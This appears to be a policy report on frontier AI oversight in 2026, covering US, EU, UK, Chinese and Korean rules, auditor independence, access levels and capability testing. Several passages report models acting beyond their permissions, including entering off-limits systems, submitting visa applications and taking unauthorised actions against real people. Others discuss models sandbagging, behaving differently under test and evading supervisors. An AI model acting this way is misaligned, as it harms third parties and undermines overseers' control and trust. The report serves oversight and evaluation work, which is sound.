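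Classifying the test questions makes sense because a developer could train on them and an attacker could learn from them. That reason doesn't apply to the definition of a covered model, the steps of the review or the way officials choose partners, and the administration has not explained why it withholds those too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) identifies another weakness: the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outsider to catch errors. It proposes publishing the criteria for trusted partners and adding an outside assessor, while leaving the final decision with security-cleared agencies. That seems a reasonable compromise, since it would keep the questions secret and still let a small developer find out which rules apply to it.

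### The White House accord

By September the government had to worry about models' own behaviour as well as their use by criminals. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their models had got into off-limits systems during testing. On 29 September Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an independent auditor or evaluator check it too, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole process.

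Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no regulatory requirement. It states that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the administration stopped short of this because it prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, an approach the vice president praised at the signing. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as more or less settled.

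Anyone searching for federal rules also needs to know that, on the day of the signing, Trump ordered the term "artificial intelligence" replaced with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The government's AI task force is accordingly called the Super Intelligence Force, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it.

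In its first "action", the task force told laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). This followed an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted a charter and commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. It has 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to advise on how the government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

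The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the task force met the signatories, which now include SpaceX in place of its subsidiary xAI. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment on the board is weaker, since the companies "will aim" to have an independent committee review compliance by that date, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

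These are the first federal commitments on frontier safety with deadlines that outsiders can check. Outsiders will easily see whether a company has named an auditor, but it will be harder to tell whether the auditor achieves anything. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies also have to hire them a month before the standards are due, and since the standards are internal, an auditor may end up judging a company by standards it set for itself.

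No agency can punish a signatory merely for missing a date. A company that falsely told customers it had an auditor might face an ordinary deception case, but only over that statement. Companies that didn't sign have made no such promises. Microsoft, for example, is not among the six signatories, although it signed a testing agreement with CAISI in May and attended the August meeting.

### State laws and pre-emption

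The binding American rules on frontier safety come from the states. California's SB 53, which the state's attorney general enforces, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and also covers incident reports and whistleblower protection. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California, so the law already applies to most of the leading developers.

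New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Its duties begin on 1 January 2027. The attorney general can sue developers that break them, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. Illinois's SB 315 is a third state measure on frontier developers, so a company that complies with California's law still needs to check the New York and Illinois measures.

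Whether these laws last depends on whether federal law pre-empts, or overrides, them. Congress can pre-empt state law by statute, but a president's opposition alone cannot, and neither Executive Order 14409 nor the accord displaces SB 53. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked for a legislative proposal that would override many of them. In March 2026 the White House released a national policy framework that urged Congress to act.

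Supporters of pre-emption argue that a model is the same product in every state and that fifty sets of rules would burden developers, especially small ones. They add that national security risks are a federal matter. The argument about burden is weaker for frontier safety than for AI in general, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act exempt small companies from their main duties and closely resemble each other. Opponents reply that Congress has no federal standard to replace the state laws. If it overrode those laws now, American developers would go from having a few enforceable duties at home to having almost none. A federal statute with equivalent duties would answer most of that objection, and companies would have one set of rules to learn instead of three.

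The FRONTIER Act is the most developed proposal for federal duties, but it is still a bill. Its sponsors introduced it in the House in July 2026 and would have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. One sponsor, Representative Lori Trahan, argues that oversight belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned", rather than with the security services. The Congressional Research Service lists other proposals that are not yet binding, including a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would also deal with transparency and the security testing of frontier models.

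### The European Union

European lawmakers also wanted to avoid a different set of rules in each country, so they put binding duties in one law, the AI Act, which applies directly in all 27 EU member states. The Act's purpose, set out in Article 1, is to improve how the single market works and encourage trustworthy AI, while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights.

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. Every provider must keep technical documentation, give the businesses that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of some open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. Providers of models with systemic risk, the category for the most capable models, must also evaluate them (including by trying to make them misbehave), assess and reduce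 the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025.

These duties are broad, and the Code of Practice of July 2025 turns them into specific steps. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary and gives a company an agreed way to show that it complies. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties and must show compliance some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

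The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties, so for the first year a provider could break the law without facing a penalty from the Commission. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, require a provider to reduce a risk, restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines. It has had these powers for only four months, which is too short a time to judge how it will use them.

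In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, to simplify the AI Act. Negotiators for Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to postpone the rules on high-risk uses, such as AI in hiring, until December 2027, and those on AI built into regulated products until August 2028. The delay does not apply to the duties for general-purpose models.

### The United Kingdom, China and South Korea

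Britain has no statute on frontier models. The government's 2023 white paper left AI to existing regulators, such as those for medicines and financial services, arguing that rushing to legislate could hold back innovation. In 2024 a new government promised requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but Parliament has not enacted any. The AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests models that developers choose to share, but has no power to order developers to change them. It has considerable access to these models. Nolan reports that in July 2026 the institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with key cyber safeguards switched off, and recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

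China mainly regulates AI services offered to the public. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have applied since 15 August 2023, and the Cyberspace Administration of China leads enforcement alongside other ministries. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. The measures' stated aims are to support the healthy development of AI and protect national security and the public interest, and they include controls on political content. They do not cover a model that a company develops and uses internally without offering it to the public in China, so they leave out much of what American and European lawmakers worry about in frontier models. Other Chinese laws on data and cybersecurity still apply to these models.

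South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. It aims to strengthen national competitiveness and protect people's rights, and it combines support for the industry with duties on developers. Developers of models above a compute threshold must identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life and have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. These duties already apply, but the Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces the Act, has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines, so developers are unlikely to be fined before 2027.

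### The rules in December 2026

| Country | Instrument | Binding on developers? | Enforcer | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | CAISI testing agreements | No, developers choose to sign | None; the centre runs the tests | August 2024, extended 5 May 2026 |
| United States | Executive Order 14409 and its testing framework | No, though the order binds federal agencies | None; the NSA director designates models | 2 June 2026; framework August 2026 |
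| United States | White House accord | No | None; the task force follows progress | 29 September 2026; first deadlines 31 December 2026 |
| United States | FRONTIER Act | No, still a bill | None yet | None yet |
| United States (California) | SB 53 | Yes | State attorney general | 1 January 2026 |
| United States (New York) | RAISE Act | Yes, from its start date | State attorney general | 1 January 2027 |
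| European Union | AI Act, general-purpose models | Yes | European Commission | 2 August 2025; enforcement 2 August 2026 |
| European Union | Code of Practice | No, but it is a way to show compliance with the Act | European Commission, through the Act | July 2025 |
| United Kingdom | Testing by the AI Security Institute | No | None | November 2023 |
| China | Interim Measures on generative AI services | Yes, for services offered to the public | Cyberspace Administration of China and other ministries | 15 August 2023 |
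| South Korea | AI Basic Act | Yes | Ministry of Science and ICT | 22 January 2026; grace period for fines |

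## Choosing who tests the model and what they may see

A company that signed the White House accord could meet its 31 December deadline for hiring an auditor by paying a firm to read its safety policies for two weeks, or by letting specialists observe its next model during training. Customers told only that the company "has an auditor" can't tell which it did. A useful rule therefore has to specify who may do the audit and what the developer must show them.

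### Five kinds of tester

A developer's own staff know the model best. They can test it without delay at any stage of training and inspect whatever they like. But their employer has a commercial reason to hurry, and their managers decide what to publish. No serious proposal would replace them, so the disagreement is about who should check their work.

The developer can pay a contractor to test its models. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a deal under which the consulting firm Accenture will assess Anthropic's models, attack them to find weaknesses (red-teaming) and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. A large contractor can add staff quickly, but a client can drop a contractor whose findings it dislikes. In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc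 (2026) points out that Accenture has a further conflict of interest because no other customer has a larger deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic will pay for the evaluations directly, although it said in announcing the deal that pooled or government money would be better, if either existed.

Nonprofit evaluators get most of their money elsewhere. The best known is METR, which studies what AI models can do on their own and how risky they are. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. It isn't wholly separate from the industry, because AI companies give it free computing (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*). *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that it works from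 a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to step aside, and adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR might agree with some of this. In an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said it had never meant to claim that it audits companies or provides meaningful oversight.

A licensed private body would have a legal right to see what it needs, and the government could take away its licence for poor work. No such body exists yet for frontier AI, because the FRONTIER Act is still a bill.

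Government institutes have no commercial interest in the result and can work with classified information, but they are short of money. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the budget of CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Sexton gives a figure of $15 million. Anthropic's planned investment alongside Accenture averages at least $200 million a year, twenty times the ABC News figure.

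| Tester | Independence | Skill | Access | Speed | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | None | Best knowledge of its own model | Complete | Immediate | Developer |
| Paid contractor | Weak, since the client can end the contract | Varies by firm | Set by contract | Fast | Developer |
| Nonprofit evaluator | Stronger on money, weaker on social ties | High, but few staff | By the developer's consent | Days for a quick test, months for a deep one | Mostly donors |
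| Licensed private body | Depends on the licensing rules | Unproven | By law | Reports at least every six months | Developer hires it |
| Government institute | Independent of developers, but exposed to politicians | Strong on classified threats, but few staff | By agreement in the US and Britain, by law in the EU | Up to 30 days under Executive Order 14409 | Taxpayers |

The developer should do most of the testing, since it is quickest and has the most information. An outsider should then repeat a sample of the tests and add some that the developer has reason to neglect, while a government institute covers threats that involve secrets. The outsider's funding and access should not depend on the developer's goodwill, but now they nearly always do.

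### Kinds of access

Suppose a developer claims that its model can't help anyone plan a cyberattack. An assessor with ordinary access sends requests through the API, the interface that customers' software uses, and sees only the answers. If a request is refused, the model may lack the skill, it may have learned to decline, or a separate filter may have blocked the request. Testing with the filter switched off rules out the filter, and testing a version of the model without refusal training rules out learned refusal.

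Assessors learn more if they can read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. It may show that the model worked out an attack and then left it out of its answer. Logits, the scores a model gives each possible next word fragment, show how close it came to answering differently. With "white-box" access to the weights and the activity inside the network, assessors can train the model further to draw out hidden skills, or look for signs that it is underperforming on purpose.

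None of this shows how the company behaves, so an assessor also needs access to its records and staff. When METR reviewed a 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic gave it internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. If a document shows that the safety team approved a release, an employee might add that the team had only one afternoon to decide.

Even a good tester can draw only weak conclusions from shallow access. Before Claude Mythos 5 was released in June, METR (2026) used the API to test the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, and METR couldn't put an upper limit on its abilities. METR judged the advance to be roughly on trend, partly because of a little extra evidence from Anthropic, the model's developer.

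An assessor who sees only models about to be released will miss those a company keeps for its own use. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically, whether or not anyone is releasing a model.

Deep access increases the risk of theft, because every outsider who holds a model's weights is another target. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Assessors can reduce the risk by doing the most sensitive work on the developer's premises and letting only part of the team see the material.

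### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how far readers can rely on an audit. Each higher level gives the auditor more time and access, and rules out more ways the auditor could be wrong.

An **AAL-1 (limited assurance)** audit takes from a few weeks to a few months and concentrates on one system. The auditor uses the API to test several versions, can switch safety filters on and off, and sees a small amount of internal information. This is enough to find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, or glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. It isn't enough to find abilities that take skill to elicit, or anything the company hides, because the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found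 no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack.

At **AAL-2 (moderate assurance)**, the auditor spends months on the work, sees part of the model's internals, and reads training logs, decision records and reports of past incidents. It repeats some of the company's own tests, interviews staff from several departments and checks that customers get the same model it examined. It can catch a company that publishes only its best results or ignores its own release procedure. It still assumes that the parts it sampled are typical and that nobody is deliberately deceiving it.

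At **AAL-3, the high-assurance level**, the engagement lasts years, and the lead auditor can examine any model, decision or internal message that bears on safety. The auditor also tracks the company's computing use closely enough to notice a large undisclosed training run. Someone other than the company must fund the audit. A determined company could still defeat the audit by tampering with the monitoring equipment.

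At **AAL-4 (very high assurance)**, the auditor assumes that the company may be cheating and has great resources to do so. Several separate teams make unannounced inspections, check tamper-evident logs, and take sample chips apart to look for alterations. The paper compares this to verifying an arms treaty and suggests that an agreement between the United States and China might need it.

The paper very roughly estimates that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at higher levels. Some of its contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that might do the audits, so they may be optimistic about what audits can achieve. In any case, the costs are small compared with the roughly $500 million spent on computing for a leading model. A $1 million audit would add 0.2% to that, or 2% if the estimate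 is ten times too low.

The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier developers generally and AAL-2 soon for those with the most advanced models. It expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 in 2027 at the earliest. If a law requires "an audit" without naming a level, developers will tend to choose the cheapest kind, and the public may take it as protection against fraud, which AAL-1 can't detect.

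### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Outsiders have long tested models before release. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early model versions since GPT-4, and Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 for deception and sabotage. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, where it can also watch training, follow decisions and talk to employees.

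According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company began giving a METR team employee-like access in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including Accenture and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

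These terms are better than METR's earlier ones. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have blocked their review or cut any part of it. Anthropic cut nothing, but readers had to rely on METR's statement to know that, and they would not have known about the review if Anthropic had blocked it.

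The new terms had a hard test in November, when METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the evidence could help other AI developers go faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it, so it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers know roughly where evidence is missing, but they can't check METR's reasoning. Somebody outside both organisations, most naturally a regulator, should be able to read the full version.

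OpenAI followed in mid-November, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Delays matter because a warning about a model is much less useful once customers have been using it for two months.

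Amodei, who promised Anthropic's programme in September, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges rejects the comparison because bank supervisors have legal powers, while METR is there only by invitation. METR does lack that authority, but it can still learn a great deal and publish it. Six people who spend every day with the staff they assess may also come to share their views. Bank regulators rotate their resident examiners for this reason, and AI evaluators should do the same.

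### How the FRONTIER Act would license assessors

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would give assessors of the largest developers a right of access. To become an independent verification organisation (IVO), an organisation would apply to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Its application would set out its tests, how it would keep them up to date, how it would have developers correct problems, and its staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary could license it only after finding it independent of the AI industry and every part of its plan adequate.

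IVOs would have to report their sources of funding and check their own staff and leaders for conflicts of interest. The bill leaves the details to regulations due within 180 days of enactment, so nobody knows yet how much income from AI companies would disqualify an applicant. The bill is more specific about the yearly compliance audit for large developers, where neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other and payment can't depend on the result. That audit covers whether a company followed its own safety framework. An IVO would also judge whether the framework was good enough, which matters because a company can comply fully with a weak framework.

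Each very large developer would hire an IVO and give it prompt access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The developer could impose reasonable security rules, but the IVO would have to describe in its report any important limit on what it saw. Suppose the IVO finishes a report on 1 March. It sends the report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, which makes it harder for the developer to bargain over the wording. The developer has 14 days, until 15 March, to state in writing how it will carry out the recommended corrections. The IVO then has seven days, until 22 March, to give a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate. By 31 March the developer must send the government a summary that includes this opinion, and publish the main findings with a redacted copy of the report. The next report is due within six months, or sooner if the IVO thinks the risks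 justify it.

Urgent findings would have shorter deadlines. If an IVO learned that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have to report this within seven days. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

The bill would protect a licensed IVO from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm from a model it had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Victims of a cyberattack that destroyed $2 billion of property but hurt nobody could not sue the IVO, even if it had lied. There is a good argument for some immunity, because an organisation that earns a few million dollars a year can't insure itself against a billion-dollar claim, and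 few would apply for a licence without protection. But the bill gives more immunity than this argument supports. Congress could instead cap an IVO's liability for carelessness and leave it fully liable for deliberate deception.

Because an IVO would face little risk of being sued, its main worry would be losing its licence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if models the IVO had verified failed to keep catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, unless the IVO had flagged the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. That exception rewards frank reports, but catastrophes are rare, so a lenient IVO might please its clients for many years before anyone noticed. Developers would choose their own IVOs, but the Under Secretary should assign them instead, or at least approve any change so that a developer can't quietly replace a strict one.

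### Independence within the US government

Government testers don't need a developer's fees, but they can lack independence in other ways. Under Executive Order 14409, for example, the NSA director both sets the hacking standard and applies it.

The Federation of American Scientists wants to add an outside assessor and suggests federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and one run by MITRE. These centres have secure buildings and suitable experts, and they don't depend on AI companies for money because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. They would probably catch technical errors. But under this proposal the Defense Department would choose the centre, and the NSA is part of that department, so the centre might hesitate to contradict the NSA's director. Another department should choose the assessor.

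CAISSI's problem is political. In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed The Information's report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to its science and cybersecurity chiefs. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. According to ABC News, two former government officials told the Associated Press in November that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

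The centre was already weak. Its director lost the job within days of starting in April, his replacement resigned after a few months, and it still has no permanent leader. It has also stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress began asking why in August. Being closer to the president may well bring the centre more influence and money, as some people argue, but it would also give a White House that wants American AI companies to succeed a say over findings that could embarrass those companies. No public evidence shows that anyone has changed a result, but outsiders can't check while the centre publishes nothing. A duty to publish at least a summary of each test would therefore help more than a reorganisation.

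### Lessons from aviation, securities and accounting

Other industries have relied on private inspectors for decades. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises manufacturers to have some of their own employees certify parts of the design on its behalf. The manufacturer pays these employees, but the FAA supervises them and can keep any decision for itself.

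This system failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software reacted to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) found that the FAA had delegated too much and understood the software too poorly. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond when the software misfired, and the committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the respondents who did FAA work at Boeing reported undue pressure. Boeing had about 1,500 such employees, while the FAA office that supervised them had fewer than 50 staff. A regulator can delegate testing, but it needs enough experts of its own to notice what the delegates miss,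 and a rule that bad results must be reported directly to it.

American brokers have an inspector outside the firm, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which is a private nonprofit. Most brokers that deal with the public must join it and pay its fees. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members, and can fine or expel them, while a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves the rules and hears appeals. Brokers can't choose a more lenient inspector, which removes the worst incentive in a market of competing auditors, the incentive to win clients by being lenient. FINRA can also stand up to any one member because it has about 3,000. An AI version might depend on six companies for nearly all its income, so a threat by one of them to withhold its fees or fight it in court would be serious.

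Companies choose and pay their own financial auditors. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing in 2000 and another $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal the next year. Congress responded in 2002 by barring auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors. The board found serious deficiencies in about 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023, though it tends to pick risky ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. This body's rules would need to cover what evaluators buy from AI companies as well as what they sell to them, since Accenture is a customer of the company it evaluates.

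*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) suggests that changing who pays auditors can make them more honest. It describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. These auditors also knew that others might recheck their readings. They were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories cut their emissions. The researchers changed several things at once, so the pool may not explain all of the improvement. Measuring pollution is also much easier than judging a frontier model. Still, AI companies could pay into a similar pool now, without waiting for Congress.

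### The shortage of assessors

The most practical objection is that too few people are qualified to test frontier models. Hatheway observes that most researchers who can evaluate these models work for the companies that build them, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Good tests are scarce too. METR couldn't set an upper bound on Mythos 5's abilities, partly because it didn't have enough hard tasks ready to use. If a law required audits before enough auditors were trained, companies would buy certificates from people who didn't understand what they were certifying.

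Relatively few assessors would be needed, because the strictest duties would apply to only a few companies. If six developers each needed a full-time team of 30, the total would be 180 people. METR's new funding and Anthropic and Accenture's planned spending could pay for many of them. An IVO could also subcontract specialists in fields such as biosecurity while remaining responsible for the whole assessment, so no organisation would need to employ every kind of expert.

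The FRONTIER Act would require very large developers to hire an IVO, starting a year after the government first licensed one with room for clients. Congress's audit office would report each year on whether there were enough IVOs. But if no IVO ever got a licence, the requirement would never take effect. Congress could close that gap by setting a fixed start date and having CAISSI, a government institute, do the assessments until private assessors were ready. CAISSI would need far more than $10 million a year to do this.

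Strict independence rules make the shortage worse, because the obvious recruits are people who have just left an AI company. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends cooling-off periods for people who move in either direction between the industry and auditing. A two-year ban on all such recruits would exclude many of the people who best know how a developer might hide a problem. It would be better to let them test other companies' models immediately, provided they sell their shares, and bar them from testing their former employer's models for a few years.

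## Running the tests and reading the numbers

Once qualified testers have access to a model, they name a specific harm it might cause, such as helping someone attack a hospital. They choose tasks that represent that harm and decide what score would be alarming. Then they run the tasks, attack the model's safeguards and observe how it behaves when nobody is trying to make it misbehave. Choices at each step can greatly change the final score.

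### Naming the harm and setting the threshold

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety frameworks of twelve developers. The frameworks start from threat models, which are plausible accounts of how a model could contribute to a catastrophe. The most common are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Some frameworks add loss of control, in which a model evades its human supervisors.

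The threat model determines which tasks belong in the test. To break into a computer system, an attacker has to find a weakness in its software and then write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the weakness. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit-writing, and put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. It was much less clear whether the model had also become better at finding weaknesses, because there was no good benchmark for that. A tester who treated the combined score as a measure of hacking in general would have overlooked the ability to find weaknesses.

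Nine of the twelve frameworks set capability thresholds, mostly in words. For example, OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, compared with the tools they had in 2021. People can disagree about what counts as meaningful, so testers need to agree on the tasks, the number of attempts and the score before the first run. The EU Code of Practice calls for measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. SB 53 requires large developers to describe their thresholds but lets them choose which thresholds to use.

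Testers also need to choose a scoring rule. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI gives a model credit on its hardest hacking puzzles if it succeeds at least once in 12 attempts, while many other benchmarks average single attempts. Suppose a model succeeds on 20% of its attempts at every task. It would score 20% if single attempts were averaged, but $1 - 0.8^{12}$, or 93%, if one success in 12 attempts were enough. Single attempts are the fairer measure if one failure would alert the victim, but not if the attacker can keep trying.

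A developer that chooses the scoring rule after seeing the results can place this model above or below almost any threshold. The simplest protection is to give the threshold and the scoring rule to an outside evaluator before testing starts. If the test turns out to have a real fault, the evaluator can change the rule and publish the results under both versions.

### How testers measure the main risks

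| Risk | What testers measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Success at breaking into small target systems and whole simulated networks | Most simulated networks have no defenders |
| Biological weapons | Accuracy on questions that experts write; how much the model helps novices | Answering questions is easier than laboratory work, and small trials give vague answers |
| Loss of control | Ability to self-replicate or underperform on purpose; conduct when the model has a chance to sabotage work | The model may behave differently when it recognises a test |
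| Automated AI research | Length of the software tasks a model can finish; how much it speeds up a developer's own staff | Writing software is only part of research |

A biology uplift trial compares novices who work with the model to novices who work without it. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' success rates. Suppose each group has 40 people, and 10 succeed with the model compared with 4 without it. The uplift is 15 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 31 points, so the result is consistent with the model making no difference or a large one.

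Much of the public evidence on the other risks comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). To assess the risk of losing control of AI, AISI tests whether models can self-replicate and whether they strategically underperform, since a model would need abilities like these to escape supervision.

A common measure for automated AI research is the time horizon. A model with an 80% time horizon of two hours succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* calculates from METR's data that time horizons in software engineering have doubled about every four months since late 2024. Software skill doesn't guarantee good research, so METR also used Anthropic's internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up the company's work when it assessed Anthropic.

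### AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview

Cyber tests are easier to score than most, because a break-in either works or fails. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes how AISI tested the model on two kinds of task before Anthropic deployed it in April 2026.

In the first kind, capture-the-flag challenges, the model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden string of text. AISI sorts these challenges into four difficulty levels and averages five runs of each. It allowed up to 2.5 million tokens per run on the two easier levels and up to 50 million on the two harder ones. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

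The second kind was a cyber range, a simulated network that the model had to take over. The range called The Last Ones requires a 32-step attack, from reconnaissance to control of the whole company network, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. The model began with access to the network and explicit instructions to attack it. It had 10 attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of the 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview never completed Cooling Tower, a second range that simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary computer systems that lead to the equipment, so the failure is little evidence of how well it could attack the equipment itself.

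AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems on its own, once it had been given access to the network. The ranges had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so AISI could not say how the model would perform against a well-defended company.

### Why a capability result is a lower bound

AISI said "at least" partly because the model was still making progress when it reached the 100-million-token limit. A model that breaks into a network under fair conditions clearly has the skill to do so, but one that fails may lack the skill, or the tester may have given it a poor prompt, the wrong tools or too little computing power. Elicitation is the work of ruling out those problems with the test. Only seven of the twelve frameworks include a commitment to it.

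McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tried three simple kinds of elicitation. They raised the token budget, had the model summarise its earlier work so it could keep going, and let it submit more than one answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, raising the budget from the usual 64,000 tokens to 5 million added about 12 percentage points on average. On FrontierMath, raising it from 1 million to 10 million tokens also added about 12 points. But on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, a far larger budget added less than half a point.

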